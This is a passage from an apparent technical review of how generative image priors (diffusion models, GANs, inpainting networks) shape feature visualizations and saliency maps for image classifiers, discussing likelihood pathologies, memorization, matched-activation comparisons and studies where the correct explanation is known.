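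They then computed log p for 50,000 greyscale test photographs of 64 by 64 pixels. The highest and lowest densities differed by a factor of about 10^14,000. Images with the highest densities showed small objects on blank, often white, backgrounds, while those with the lowest were filled with dense texture. Changing a photograph's brightness made little difference, but lowering its contrast raised its density.

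For comparison, the probability densities of 50,000 draws from a 4,096-dimensional Gaussian would typically span a factor of about 10^167. The Gaussian is therefore a poor guide to how widely density varies across photographs.

A set of 50,000 images can contain both extremes because low-density images occupy a much larger volume, which offsets their low density, as in the Gaussian's typical set. For example, gravel can be rearranged in far more ways than a white background can be varied without spoiling it. Guth and colleagues measured this as the number of directions in which an image can change at a given scale and remain plausible. Over a wide range of scales, densely textured images could change in almost all 4,096 directions and plain ones in far fewer.

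### Blank, blurred and cartoon images at the highest densities

If plain photographs have higher densities than textured ones, images plainer than any photograph might have even higher densities. Karczewski and colleagues looked for such images in existing diffusion models. Finding an exact mode takes too much computation, so they ran the ordinary sampler down to a chosen noise level and then continued without adding new noise.

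A Gaussian example shows the effect. If every clean pixel value is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution, an image xᵢ at noise level i ends up as √aᵢ·xᵢ. Stopping the static at aᵢ = 0.5 shrinks the standard deviation of the finished pixels from 1 to 0.71, and stopping it near pure noise gives an almost blank image. (DiG-IN's sampler adds no static either, but it follows the score function at half strength, and in this example that leaves the standard deviation at 1.)

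With models of faces, churches and ImageNet photographs, the method produced blank images when the static stopped early, cartoon-like drawings when it stopped at moderate noise levels, and blurred pictures when it stopped late. The training sets contained no cartoons. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object, none of the 512 ordinary samples tested at each noise level had a higher density than the method's results. The same thing happened in latent diffusion models.

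They also blurred 192 test photographs of faces by six different amounts, and more blur always gave a higher likelihood. Across the 1,344 blurred and original images, the model's log density had a 97% correlation with how small the image file was after compression. That figure probably overstates the relationship for ordinary photographs, since six sevenths of the images were blurred, and blurring both shrinks the file and raises the density. But Guth and colleagues found a relationship in the same direction in unaltered photographs. An ideal compression scheme uses −log₂ p(x) bits to encode an image, so images with higher density have shorter descriptions, and a simple image such as a cartoon can have a higher density than a photograph.

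*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) found the same problem in earlier models, and concludes that likelihoods alone cannot identify a model's training set or images like it. In its best-known case, models trained on CIFAR-10 gave higher likelihoods to SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, than to CIFAR-10 itself. The paper also proves that this would happen in one family of normalizing flows whatever parameter values the models learned. According to *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021), unfamiliar images are particularly likely to receive higher likelihoods when they are simpler than the training images.

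If a model of 32 by 32 colour images correctly describes its own data as independent standard normal values, images whose values have half that standard deviation get a log density 1,152 nats higher on average than the model's own data, although the model would practically never generate one. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, propose the same explanation, a mismatch between a model's typical set and its regions of highest density. Their test flags images whose likelihood is unusually high or low, and it caught several of the difficult cases. Guth and colleagues found that likelihoods ordinarily vary over a very wide range, which limits what such a test can show about a single image.

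Better training may not help. Krusinga, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the (un)interpretability of natural image distributions using generative models*, argue that even the true density of photographs would be hard to interpret. They computed densities for images from a GAN with the formula

p(x) = p(z)·|det JᵀJ|^(−1/2),

where z is the code and J is the matrix of derivatives of the generator, which measures how far it stretches the code space at that point. Among handwritten digits, the densest images were all 1s, even when they had removed every 1 from the training set. A GAN trained on CIFAR-10 gave handwritten 1s higher densities than most CIFAR-10 photographs. That last result is less secure than it looks. A generated image comes with its code, but a handwritten 1 has none here, so its density came from a second network that had learned to predict densities from the GAN's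 own images.

### Why maximizing p(x) suffers more than sampling

Suppose a collection contains as many images of 1s as of 8s, and the 1s vary 10% less than the 8s in each of 50 directions. The peak density of the 1s is then about 194 times higher. A sampler still draws 1s and 8s equally often, but an optimizer that maximizes density always returns a 1.

Maximizing log p(x) + β·s(x), where s(x) is a unit's activation, still favors high-density images that don't activate the unit unless the guidance strength β is huge. The factor of 10^14,000 corresponds to about 32,400 nats. Suppose a unit has activation 10 on woven fabric and 0 on an egg against a white wall, and the egg picture's density is higher by that factor. The fabric picture then scores higher only if β exceeds 3,240. A sampler's output depends instead on how often each kind of picture occurs. If 1% of photographs show fabric and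 the rest don't activate the unit, β = 1 is enough to make fabric more than 99% of the samples.

The maximum also depends on how the computer stores the image, which has nothing to do with the unit. If a brightness u is equally likely to have any value between 0 and 1, and a file stores v = u² instead of u, the density of v is 1/(2√v), which is highest at black. Storing every image this way leaves the samples and activations unchanged but changes which image has the highest density. Krusinga and colleagues found that densities computed on a GAN's codes matched people's intuitions about ordinary and unusual images better than densities computed on pixels did. This suggests that searching for a probable code will return different images from searching for probable pixels.

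The problem is worst for methods that follow the gradient of log p(x) upward with little or no noise, as Plug and Play Generative Networks do. The best images from these networks don't look like cartoons, perhaps because the method weights the class much more heavily than the prior and its generator can only draw detailed pictures. DGN-AM and DiG-IN avoid the problem because they don't use a density. EnergyDPS adds the full amount of noise in its ordinary denoising steps, which should protect it. But if Xu and colleagues are right that DPS behaves more like an optimizer than a sampler, it may still be drawn somewhat towards plain images. This would most affect units that respond to fine texture, since the images that activate them most have low densities.

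### Units that respond to rare images

Sampling from a generative model does not make up for gaps in its training data. Merger and Goldt (2026) argue in *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models* that one model can generalize for common kinds of image and copy its training data for rare ones. They start from the fact that a perfectly fitted diffusion model amounts to a set of bumps of probability, one on each training image. Where the bumps overlap, they merge into a smooth density, but where they stay separate, sampling returns the nearest training image.

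Let p_in(x) be the probability that a random photograph lies within a fixed distance of x. A training set of P photographs contains P·p_in(x) such neighbours of x on average, and the chance that it contains none is (1 − p_in(x))^P. In ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs, an image with p_in = 10⁻⁴ has about 130 neighbours on average, while one with p_in = 10⁻⁷ has an 88% chance of having none. Merger and Goldt prove that, as the number of dimensions grows, the change from smooth to isolated becomes sharp and happens roughly where the expected number of neighbours passes one.

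They tested this on diffusion models trained on subsets of CIFAR-10, starting from 1,000 images. For each training image, they measured the average squared distance to its ten nearest neighbours. Then they generated new images and counted one as a copy if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest. The models copied isolated training images more often, and the same model produced new images in regions where training images were close together. As the training set grew, copying declined everywhere but lasted longest where images were sparse. The models also copied more photographs of cars and trucks than of aeroplanes and ships, which vary less, and more portraits with hats than without.

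The change in the experiments was gradual, though, and they did not measure the threshold itself. Pixel distance is also only a rough measure of rarity. Merger and Goldt suspect that aeroplanes and ships count as crowded because of their uniform blue backgrounds. An unusual kite in a blue sky might count as well covered for the same reason, even though the model has hardly any data on kites. Merger and Goldt add that a different notion of distance may apply to latent diffusion models.

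Many units respond to rare content. If a sparse autoencoder feature is active on one photograph in 100,000, ImageNet contains about 13 examples. A generative model trained on ImageNet has learned fur, sky and edges from the other photographs, so it is better off than a network trained only on those 13, which would copy them. But guidance moves every sample to the part of the distribution that the model learned mainly from those 13 photographs.

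If the sampler copies training images there, the researcher has only repeated dataset search on the prior's training collection, and the results will include whatever was in the background of the originals. The images will be sharp, natural and much alike, which a viewer will take as a sign that the feature is narrowly selective. Comparing each generated image with its nearest training images, as Merger and Goldt did, would easily reveal the copying if the collection is available.

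An older experiment by Sehwag, Hazirbas and colleagues (2022), in *Generating High Fidelity Data from Low-density Regions using Diffusion Models*, seems to conflict with this. They steered an ImageNet diffusion model towards rare images and found no sign of memorization. They used a classifier's features to define rarity because the diffusion model's own likelihoods did not match human judgement. In a classifier's features, generated images were on average 0.42 from their nearest training image, compared with 0.29 for real validation images. They also inspected by eye the closest 500 of 60 billion pairs of generated and training images, and found variations on the training images but no copies.

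The comparison of averages is weak evidence. Rare photographs lie further from other images than common ones do, so rare validation images would have been a fairer baseline than the full validation set. The guidance also rewarded unusual features, which pushed the generated images away from the training set. The visual inspection is more convincing. The two studies are compatible if a training set of more than a million images is large enough to prevent copying in most of the sparse regions that the guidance reached.

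Sehwag and colleagues ran into a different failure. Mild guidance worked, but strong guidance overwhelmed the denoising step and produced very low-quality images. They attribute this partly to the model being a poor approximation where training images are scarce. To fix this, they trained a second network to distinguish generated from real images and steered away from images it classified as generated. The methods for explaining units have no such correction, so increasing β to reach a rare feature's activation range can also produce very low-quality images. Sehwag and colleagues' model also sometimes made images rarer by changing the lighting, zoom or viewpoint, or by replacing the background. Images generated for a unit that responds to a rare object could likewise have an odd viewpoint unrelated to the unit.

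Such gaps barely change standard measurements of a generative model. If one in 100,000 photographs is of a certain kind, and the model generates that kind a thousand times too rarely, the KL divergence from the true distribution to the model rises by about 0.00006 nats. By comparison, a difference of 0.01 bits per pixel, the second decimal place in a published likelihood, equals 28 nats for a 64 by 64 pixel greyscale image.

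Tilting the prior toward images that excite a unit doesn't correct the prior's errors in the relative frequency of images that excite the unit equally. If the prior makes one kind of these images a thousand times too rare compared with the others, the explanation will too.

### Biased collections and compressed codes

Training collections have preferences of their own. People choose what to photograph and which pictures to put online, so a model trained on web images learns the distribution of pictures that people chose to publish. Let b(x) be the factor by which a collection over-represents an image, up to a constant. The tilted distribution is then proportional to

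p(x)·b(x)·exp(β·s(x)) = p(x)·exp(β·[s(x) + log b(x)/β]).

The bias has the same effect as adding log b(x)/β to the activation. If a collection contains centred objects three times too often relative to off-centre ones, every centred image gains the equivalent of 1.1 units of activation when β = 1, and 11 units when β = 0.1. A unit whose activation doesn't depend on position would therefore seem to respond more strongly to objects in the middle of the frame, especially under weak guidance. Sampling more images makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias. Zhou and colleagues tested an extreme case, a prior trained only on faces.

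Prompts can narrow the coverage further. DiG-IN's image generator exaggerates the effect of the prompt at every step. Karczewski and colleagues cite an explanation that such guidance improves images by avoiding samples with low likelihood. Avoiding those samples also reduces coverage. Merger and Goldt list prompts, such guidance and duplicated training images among the conditions that earlier studies found to increase copying.

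Stable Diffusion, the model behind DiG-IN and DEXTER, is also limited by working on compressed codes. In its original version, a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 values and its code has 16,384, so the decoder has to supply most of the fine detail by a fixed rule, and a search can't adjust that detail independently. If a unit responds to a fine weave or to a faint texture that people can't see, the decoder may be unable to draw it, or may draw it everywhere. A researcher can check by encoding and decoding photographs that excite the unit, without any other change, and measuring the activation again. If the activation drops sharply, the prior can't reproduce what the unit responds to, however good the search is.

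## Experiments that change the prior and keep the unit fixed

To find out how much of an explanation comes from the prior, a researcher can explain the same unit twice with different priors and compare the images. If the search method is the same, any systematic differences come from the priors, while features common to both sets of images come from the unit or from something the priors share.

The comparison needs matched activation. If q and q′ are the tilted distributions for priors p and p′, with guidance strengths β and β′, then

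log[q′(x)/q(x)] = log[p′(x)/p(x)] + (β′ − β)·s(x) + constant.

Images with equal activation have the same s(x) term, so only the priors can make one image gain probability relative to another. If one set of images has higher activations than the other, both the priors and the activations affect their relative probability.

Using the same guidance strength for both priors doesn't give the same mean activation. Suppose a second prior has half the standard deviation of the toy Gaussian prior along the pattern that the toy unit detects. At β = 5, the mean activation is 5 under the toy prior but 1.25 under the second, where it reaches 5 only at β = 20.

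Zhou and colleagues used EnergyDPS to generate images for one DINOv3 feature at increasing activations, with the same prior throughout. At low activations, the images showed green surfaces and line markings like those of a tennis court, often without a ball. At high activations, they consistently showed a tennis ball, in more varied surroundings. If one method had stopped at the lower activation and another at the higher one, a viewer might have attributed the difference to their priors. This single illustrative case doesn't show how common such shifts are.

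Agreement between priors can also mislead. In the earlier example, birds and branches have a correlation of 0.8, and explaining a unit that responds only to birds gives average values of 5 for birds and 4 for branches. A second prior with the same correlation would give the same averages and seem to confirm that the unit responds to branches. A prior in which the two were independent would give 5 for birds and 0 for branches. Two models trained on ImageNet probably share most such correlations, so it is more informative to compare priors that make different mistakes.

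### Three methods on the same DINOv3 features

Zhou and colleagues trained a transcoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder, on DINOv3's responses to ImageNet photographs and randomly picked 100 of its high-activation features. They explained each feature with MACO, DiffExplainer and EnergyDPS, tuning each method until its images activated the feature about as strongly as the four most activating ImageNet photographs did.

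The features have no labels, so the study could not check whether the images were right. It instead measured image quality with QualiCLIP and NRQM, which estimate how good an image looks without comparing it with an original. QualiCLIP is CLIP adapted to recognize degraded images, and NRQM was trained on people's ratings of artificially enlarged photographs. Higher scores are better on both.

| Method | Prior | Mean activation | QualiCLIP | NRQM |
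|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | Hand-built | 16.51 | 0.4228 | 4.4869 |
| DiffExplainer | Stable Diffusion, through a soft prompt | 15.34 | 0.3259 | 6.7460 |
| EnergyDPS | Diffusion model of ImageNet | 16.20 | 0.5791 | 6.7821 |
| EnergyDPS | Diffusion model of faces | Not reported | 0.4790 | 6.7421 |

With the ImageNet prior, EnergyDPS has the highest value on both measures at a similar activation, but its lead over DiffExplainer on NRQM is only 0.04, and the study gives no error estimates. The published text describes EnergyDPS's NRQM as comparable to MACO's and higher than DiffExplainer's, but in the reported figures it is comparable to DiffExplainer's and higher than MACO's.

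The first three rows don't isolate the effect of the prior, because the methods also search differently. DiffExplainer's images have a lower QualiCLIP score than MACO's, even though DiffExplainer uses Stable Diffusion, which can produce very realistic pictures, and MACO uses no generative model. Perhaps the search pushed the soft prompts so far from ordinary text that Stable Diffusion no longer produced good pictures. NRQM ranks the two methods in the opposite order, so the two measures don't capture the same property.

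The MACO baseline may also differ from the method Fel and colleagues published. The appendix by Zhou and colleagues expands the acronym differently and describes a method that optimizes pixels directly while keeping the activation stable under simple transformations. If that description is accurate, the baseline lacked MACO's fixed Fourier magnitudes, and its images were probably noisier than real MACO images.

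DEXTER reached an activation of only 1.4 on one feature, compared with about 15 for the other methods. Zhou and colleagues suggest that its search can settle on pictures that look plausible but don't excite the feature. QualiCLIP and NRQM scores alone would not have revealed this failure, so a comparison has to report activations as well.

### Why realistic images are weak evidence

Suppose r(x) is an image's measured quality, and that quality and activation are independent under the prior. The average quality of images from the tilted distribution q is then

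E_q[r(x)] = E_p[r(x)·exp(β·s(x))] / Z(β) = E_p[r(x)].

If a method's images have the same average quality as ordinary samples from its prior, which have nothing to do with the unit, then comparing two methods on quality only compares their priors. A diffusion model trained on photographs produces samples that look like photographs whatever the unit responds to, so it is circular to treat that realism as evidence that the method explains units well.

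Guidance can damage images, and quality measures detect some of that damage. With the same ImageNet prior, EnergyDPS's QualiCLIP score was 0.72 for features from layer 5, 0.58 for layer 20 and 0.43 for layer 25. Its lead over MACO on this measure fell from 0.27 to 0.16 and then to 0.001, although its lead on NRQM was largest at layer 25. The prior alone therefore doesn't determine the QualiCLIP score. Scoring unguided samples too would have shown how much quality the prior supplies and how much of it guidance removes.

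For one feature, Zhou and colleagues measured how far guidance moves images from the prior. They used the kernel inception distance, which compares a recognition network's activations on two sets of images. Two sets of unguided samples were 0.32 apart, and the feature's mean activation on them was about 0.001. When guidance raised the feature's mean activation to 6.2, 10.3 and 16.2, the distance increased to 29.7, 49.5 and 64.7.

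They describe the increase as consistent with their theory, but it is weak support because almost any method that drives a rarely active feature harder would move its images away from ordinary samples. Comparing this distance between methods at the same activation would have been a stronger test, but they measured it only for EnergyDPS.

If the unguided set contained 2,000 images, as the guided sets did, its activations would add up to only about 2.5, so no single image could have come close to 6. The explanations therefore depend on how the diffusion model behaves on images it almost never produces without guidance.

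### A prior that has seen only faces

The last row of the table comes from an experiment that changes only the prior. Zhou and colleagues replaced the ImageNet diffusion model with one trained on 70,000 photographs of faces and ran EnergyDPS on the same 100 features. QualiCLIP fell from 0.5791 to 0.4790, while NRQM hardly changed. They conclude that a narrow prior can distort the samples and degrade explanations, and that people should interpret an explanation relative to the prior that produced it.

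That conclusion is reasonable, but the measures are poorly suited to testing it. The face prior still beats MACO on both, keeping 36% of the ImageNet prior's lead on QualiCLIP and 98% on NRQM. Yet some features from the same transcoder seem to respond to mesh, candles or tennis, which are rare in a face model's training data. If the face prior produced faces for such a feature, its high NRQM score would be very little evidence of how well the images explain the feature. Producing mesh for a mesh feature would mean that the guidance had largely overcome the prior, which would count in the method's favor.

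The study doesn't report which of these happened, or whether a viewer would have read a different meaning from the images. It also doesn't give activations for the face prior. Weakly guided images can look better because they excite the feature less, so without matched activation even the fall in QualiCLIP is hard to interpret. Asking people to describe both sets of images would have addressed the question more directly. The study's blinded raters described images from the three main methods, but not from the face prior.

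### Adding a caption or a reference image

Zhou and colleagues also ran EnergyDPS with a second objective f(x), and here they did match the activations. They present this as a test of what happens when a method mixes a unit's activation with an outside goal. But it is also a change of prior, because

p(x)·exp(β·s(x) + η·f(x)) = [p(x)·exp(η·f(x))]·exp(β·s(x)).

The right-hand side is the tilted distribution, up to a constant, for a prior that favours images with high f(x).

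In one version, f(x) was CLIP's measure of how well the image matched a caption describing a great white shark underwater. Across four published images, the caption match rose from 4.2 to 40.8 and the content changed greatly, while the feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7. This is stronger evidence than the face experiment that a prior can change what an explanation appears to mean at matched activation. However, a prior that favours one detailed caption is an extreme case, and two broad models of photographs would probably differ much less.

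In the other version, f(x) was minus the squared pixel distance from a chosen reference image. As the weight on f(x) increased, the generated images looked more like the reference, and the activation again stayed about the same. So an image can strongly activate a feature while looking much like an image the researcher chose.

A method might therefore defeat the whole evaluation by altering one good photograph imperceptibly, separately for each of 100 features, until the feature's activation reaches 16. Adversarial perturbations make this plausible for many units. The images would pass the activation requirement and do well on both quality measures, but every feature would get the same explanation.

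Some evidence suggests that units shape the images. Zhou and colleagues kept EnergyDPS and its prior fixed and changed the kind of unit, using 100 random transcoder features and 100 random neurons. GPT-5.4, a language model that accepts images, rated from 1 to 4 how clearly each set of four images shared a concept. The features averaged 2.90 and the neurons 2.24. With a success threshold of 2.5, 74% of the features and 28% of the neurons succeeded. The prior was the same for both, so it can't explain this difference by itself, but the study doesn't report whether the activations were comparable.

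They also compared the methods by eye on several features with fairly clear meanings. EnergyDPS's images stayed close to MACO's and to the most activating photographs, while DiffExplainer's often showed something else. The agreement with MACO is more informative than that with the photographs, because EnergyDPS's prior and the photographs both come from ImageNet and share its correlations. For one neuron, all the methods produced very different images. They suggest that this neuron responds to several things, but it could also constrain the images so weakly that the priors determine most of what appears.

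### DeePSim and BigGAN on the same units

In *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* (2026), Wang and Ponce compared two generators with very different priors, mainly on neurons in monkeys but also on units of artificial networks. DeePSim, the generator that DGN-AM uses, tends to produce textures and fragments without complete objects. BigGAN, which was trained to generate photographs of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, usually produces a single realistic object.

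| Property | DeePSim | BigGAN |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers in the code | 4,096, though about 500 dimensions capture the variation in its images | 256: 128 for the class and 128 for other variation |
| Fréchet inception distance from ImageNet | 197 | 10, or 44 with random class codes |
| Median correlation with photographs it had to reconstruct | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| Median activation reached for units of two ResNet-50 networks | 5.22 | 1.115 |

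For comparison, white noise has a Fréchet inception distance of about 416 from ImageNet. BigGAN's distance of 44 is more relevant here than its distance of 10, because a search can move away from the 1,000 class codes that BigGAN learned. Even at 44, BigGAN's images are far closer to photographs than DeePSim's.

For the reconstruction test, Wang and Ponce took 101 photographs and adjusted each generator's code to minimize the pixel error. DeePSim matched many of them well. BigGAN often matched the overall colours but put a single human-like object in the middle, whatever the photograph showed. Because the target is known, the object must be an artefact of BigGAN and the search. If a search for a unit's preferred image had returned the same object, a researcher might well have concluded that the unit responds to people.

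Optimizing images with DeePSim activated individual units more strongly than optimizing them with BigGAN, both in an ordinary ResNet-50 and in one trained to withstand adversarial perturbations. This held in every layer tested, across 97,730 runs with various gradient-based optimizers. An evolutionary search, which doesn't use gradients, gave the same result on these networks and on two versions of another classifier, EfficientNet-B6.

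DeePSim's images also excited the outputs of the final classification layer more than BigGAN's did, even though BigGAN learned to draw the same 1,000 classes that these outputs represent. DeePSim's images look much less like photographs. A realistic prior can therefore greatly reduce the activation reached, even when it covers the right objects.

Wang and Ponce attribute the result to the known tendency of such classifiers to rely on texture. DeePSim may also do better because it can produce a wider range of images. If one generator can produce every image that another can, its best image for any unit is at least as good as the other's. The reconstruction results fit this explanation.

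The search may also be harder in BigGAN, which has a more complex architecture. In a separate simulation, Wang and Ponce placed invertible networks of increasing depth in front of a simple function with a maximum of 1. The transformations left that maximum unchanged, but the best value the search found fell with depth. They argue that search difficulty can't explain their results in monkeys, because DeePSim's advantage didn't hold in all the brain areas they recorded. In the artificial networks, the advantage held in every layer, so the same argument doesn't apply. But the gap was smaller in the last layers of the robust network, which suggests that the units also matter. The two generators differ in architecture, training objective and type of code, and Wang and Ponce acknowledge that they did not separate these effects.

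Because the activations are so different, some of the differences between the two generators' images may reflect the level of activation. Stopping DeePSim at the level BigGAN reached would have avoided this. The study does still measure how much of an explanation stays the same when the generator changes. Wang and Ponce compared optimized images by the similarity of their activations in a recognition network. Images for the same unit from the same generator were the most alike, followed by images for the same unit from different generators, and then images for different units from different generators. The order was the same in all four networks, and the gap between same-unit and different-unit pairs was larger in deeper layers.

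The units therefore still influence the images when the generator changes. It is less clear how large this influence is relative to the generator's, because the published comparison omits images made for different units with the same generator. If those were almost as similar as images made for the same unit, most of the similarity within a generator would come from the generator. The similarities between the two generators' images were also mostly local. For 91 units in AlexNet, an index of how strongly similarity concentrates in small patches was 0.0017 for pairs from the same unit and 0.0015 for pairs from different units, a statistically clear but small difference.

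### Filling in removed parts of a photograph

Several years earlier, researchers had tested a change of prior on a related problem. An importance map is a heatmap of the parts of a photograph that contributed to a classifier's output. Many methods produce one by removing a region and measuring how much the class probability falls:

x̄ = x ⊙ (1 − m) + f ⊙ m, importance = s(x) − s(x̄).

The mask m is 1 inside the region of the photograph being replaced and 0 elsewhere, and f is the filling. The usual fillings are grey, noise or a blurred copy, which produce images unlike those the classifier was trained on. A generative model can instead fill the region with plausible content. The photograph, classifier and region stay fixed, so comparing the results shows the effect of the filling.

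Chang, Creager and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, filled image regions with a generative model and reported more compact saliency maps with fewer artefacts. They concede that the maps' quality depends on how well the model captures what could plausibly appear in the filled region.

Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, made a more controlled comparison. They changed only the filling in three existing methods, replacing it with the output of an inpainting network called DeepFill. They first checked whether the fillings remove an object. After they masked the bird in each of 1,000 photographs, a classifier still named the right species in 26.4% of cases with blur, 13.3% with grey and 8.9% with inpainting. Noise lowered the rate further, to 4.4%, but left an unrealistic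 picture.

| Method | Localization error, grey or blur | Localization error, inpainting | Deletion measure, grey or blur | Deletion measure, inpainting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding a square patch across the image | 41.9% | 38.95% | 0.1996 | 0.1769 |
| Removing random groups of segments (LIME) | 28.05% | 26.55% | 0.1355 | 0.1171 |
| Gradually growing a mask | 24.4% | 24.03% | 0.1530 | 0.1311 |

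Lower values are better on both measures. Localization error is how often a box drawn from the map fails to overlap sufficiently with the labelled object. The deletion measure tracks the class probability as the most important pixels are removed. Inpainting improved all six results, some only slightly. With inpainting, the sliding patch's localization error is only slightly below the 39.7% from drawing a box around the whole image. The growing mask is a simplified version of an older method with an error of 29.35%, and almost all of its improvement over that method came from the simplification rather than from inpainting.

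Neither measure is neutral. Localization assumes that the classifier relies on the object, so it penalizes a map that correctly shows reliance on the background. The deletion measure replaces pixels with zeros, which produces the kind of unnatural images that inpainting was meant to avoid.

Agarwal and Nguyen also found that a large grey patch placed outside the object changed the class probability by 0.09 on average, compared with 0.04 for inpainting. The grey patch therefore spread importance in the maps into areas around the object. With LIME, the classifier labelled about 20% of the greyed-out images as "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" or a mushroom called "hen-of-the-wood". Inpainting removed this bias. It also made the maps more consistent across random seeds, although plain LIME was more consistent on images of birds and medium-sized objects.

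Inpainting has its own bias, because it can restore what the researcher is trying to remove. When a patch covered part of a freight car, DeepFill completed the car. After such a fill, the class probability falls only slightly, and the map shows the covered part as unimportant even if the classifier uses it. In the bird and branch example, suppose an image has a value of 5 for birds and 4 for branches. A grey filling that sets the bird value to 0 gives birds an importance of 5. With a correlation of 0.8, a perfect generative filling restores an average bird value of 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 from the branches alone, so the measured importance falls to 1.8. The branches correctly get an importance of zero, because changing them doesn't affect the unit. Inpainting does better here than the tilted distribution, which would show the branches.

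The result also depends on which region the generative model fills in. Chang and colleagues looked for the smallest region that preserves the classifier's output when a generative model fills in the rest of the image. Agarwal and Nguyen found that when DeepFill filled in the background around a bird, it added feathers and beaks. These could raise the class probability and make a small region look sufficient on its own.

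Diffusion models have not removed these difficulties. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) uses Stable Diffusion to fill regions when testing importance maps. It restricts the test to classes that Stable Diffusion can draw and removes at most half of the image, because the model often fills larger holes with another object. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) finds that some common fillings themselves receive a confident class label, which makes rankings of importance maps unstable. It also warns that diffusion inpainting makes it hard to separate the effect of the inpainting model from that of the classifier under study.

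## Experiments in which the answer can be checked

A generated image can look realistic or strongly activate a unit and still give the wrong idea of what the unit responds to. Some researchers have therefore studied networks whose behaviour they had arranged in advance. Others have used photographs to test ideas they got from the generated images.

### Retraining networks on altered photographs

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether the images from DGN-AM, which searches the codes of a trained generator, reflect what activates the neurons or what the generator tends to produce. They trained three new networks, each on the 1,000 ordinary ImageNet classes and 1,000 classes of altered ImageNet photographs. For one network they cut each photograph into quarters and shuffled the pieces, for another they rearranged the colour channels, and for the third they blurred the photographs. They then used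 the original generator to produce images for both sets of classes.

The images for the altered classes showed jumbled objects, wrong colours or washed-out details, while those for the ordinary classes often had coherent layouts, realistic colours and sharp textures. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the images closely reflect what the neurons learned, and that the prior is not strong enough to make every image attractive. Within each network, both halves of the classes share the same generator and search method, so the difference must come from the units. The evidence consists of images without measurements, but swapped colours are easy to recognise.

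However, this was an easy test for the generator. Ordinary robins and cut-up robins belonged to different classes, so training made the "cut-up robin" unit respond to the cutting. Suppose a number c measures how coherent an image's layout is, with mean 3 and standard deviation 1 across photographs. If a unit's activation includes the term w·c, tilting a Gaussian prior toward high activation with strength β moves the mean of c to 3 + β·w. With β = 5 and w = −1, the mean is −2 and the layout is visibly broken. If w = 0, the mean stays at 3, so the images have coherent layouts even though the unit ignores layout. DGN-AM doesn't sample from a tilted distribution, but its generator can also supply a coherent layout when the unit ignores layout.

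The experiment with retrained networks therefore shows that the generator can draw unnatural images when a unit responds strongly to them. Nguyen and colleagues also cite it as evidence that the coherent layout in an ordinary image comes from the unit, but it doesn't establish that. Even the ordinary classes are a poor guide, because their units were trained not to respond to the cut-up versions, which made them unusually likely to respond to layout. A better test would train a network only on cut-up photographs with their usual labels. If the generator still drew whole objects for that network, the layout would have to come from the prior. The result also may not extend to other architectures, since all three networks used CaffeNet, which the generator was built to invert.

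Another control concerned images that lacked a coherent layout, such as patches of fur instead of a whole dog. Nguyen and colleagues took five classes that gave such images and moved the photographs showing the whole object in a standard view into five new classes. After retraining, the images generated for the new classes included an entire school bus with wheels and windows, and a terrier standing on its feet. The generator could therefore draw these objects, but the original units had not led it to. In the original classes, between 2% (school bus) and 18% (cup) of the photographs showed a standard view, compared with 19% to 49% in five classes whose generated images often showed one.

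Image quality was a less reliable guide to a network's accuracy. Networks trained on 10% and 25% of ImageNet, with validation accuracies of 20.2% and 31.5%, produced worse images than a network with 57.4% accuracy. But within a single network, images for the 15 classes it recognized worst looked as good as those for the 15 it recognized best. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the low accuracies to confusion between similar classes, such as "tiger cat" and "tiger". That may be right, but a generator that produces good-looking images of every class would give the same result.

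When they generated videos for a network that recognizes human activities, the frames didn't follow smoothly from one another, which suggested that the network might be ignoring frame order. They tested this by shuffling the frames of a real video. The network's classification did not change substantially, so it was largely ignoring their order. The problem was probably visible because the generator produces single images and doesn't constrain how one frame follows another. A prior trained on real videos would have produced smooth motion and hidden the problem.

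### Networks altered to mislead

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, instead changed what the visualizations showed while keeping the network's behaviour on photographs almost the same. They altered trained classifiers so that optimizing an image for a unit produced something unrelated to the unit's normal role, such as the Mona Lisa. In one network, accuracy on ImageNet's validation photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In another, all 512 units of a layer gave nearly identical images, and accuracy did not change.

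An optimized image can therefore be entirely uninformative about how a unit responds to photographs, and the network's performance on its usual task may not reveal this. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that an auditor can't rely on such images to inspect a network that someone else trained. They don't know whether anyone will try such a deception, and mainly wanted to prove that it is possible.

These demonstrations used the method from *Feature Visualization*, which has only a weak prior, so we can only infer whether a natural-image prior would protect against the alterations. The alterations exploited the fact that optimized images are easy to tell apart from photographs and excite units much more strongly than photographs do.

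A perfect prior would remove the visible difference, because every sample from the tilted distribution would be a possible photograph. A network that responds normally to all possible photographs would then respond normally to the samples too. But real diffusion models are imperfect, and a network could learn to detect the traces they leave in images. Normal accuracy on a validation set also doesn't guarantee normal responses to the rare images found by a search for high activation.

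A natural-looking image can produce an abnormally high activation. Augustin and colleagues report activations for 16 neurons visualized with DiG-IN, which optimizes the inputs of Stable Diffusion. For each neuron, the generated images had a higher mean activation than the most activating training photograph. The median excess was 65%, and one neuron averaged 16.78 on generated images, compared with a maximum of 8.11 on photographs. A network altered to behave differently at such high activations could mislead DiG-IN as well. Tuning a method to the activations of the top four photographs, as Zhou and colleagues did, would largely avoid this problem.

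The EnergyDPS sampler measures a unit's activation on blurred predictions in the early denoising steps. An altered unit could therefore influence the image's layout at that stage, then respond normally once the image looked natural.

Geirhos and colleagues also examined an ordinary, unaltered network. They compared the activations that different images produce in each layer, using rank correlation, and placed the generated images on the scale

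(r_gen − r_diff) / (r_same − r_diff).

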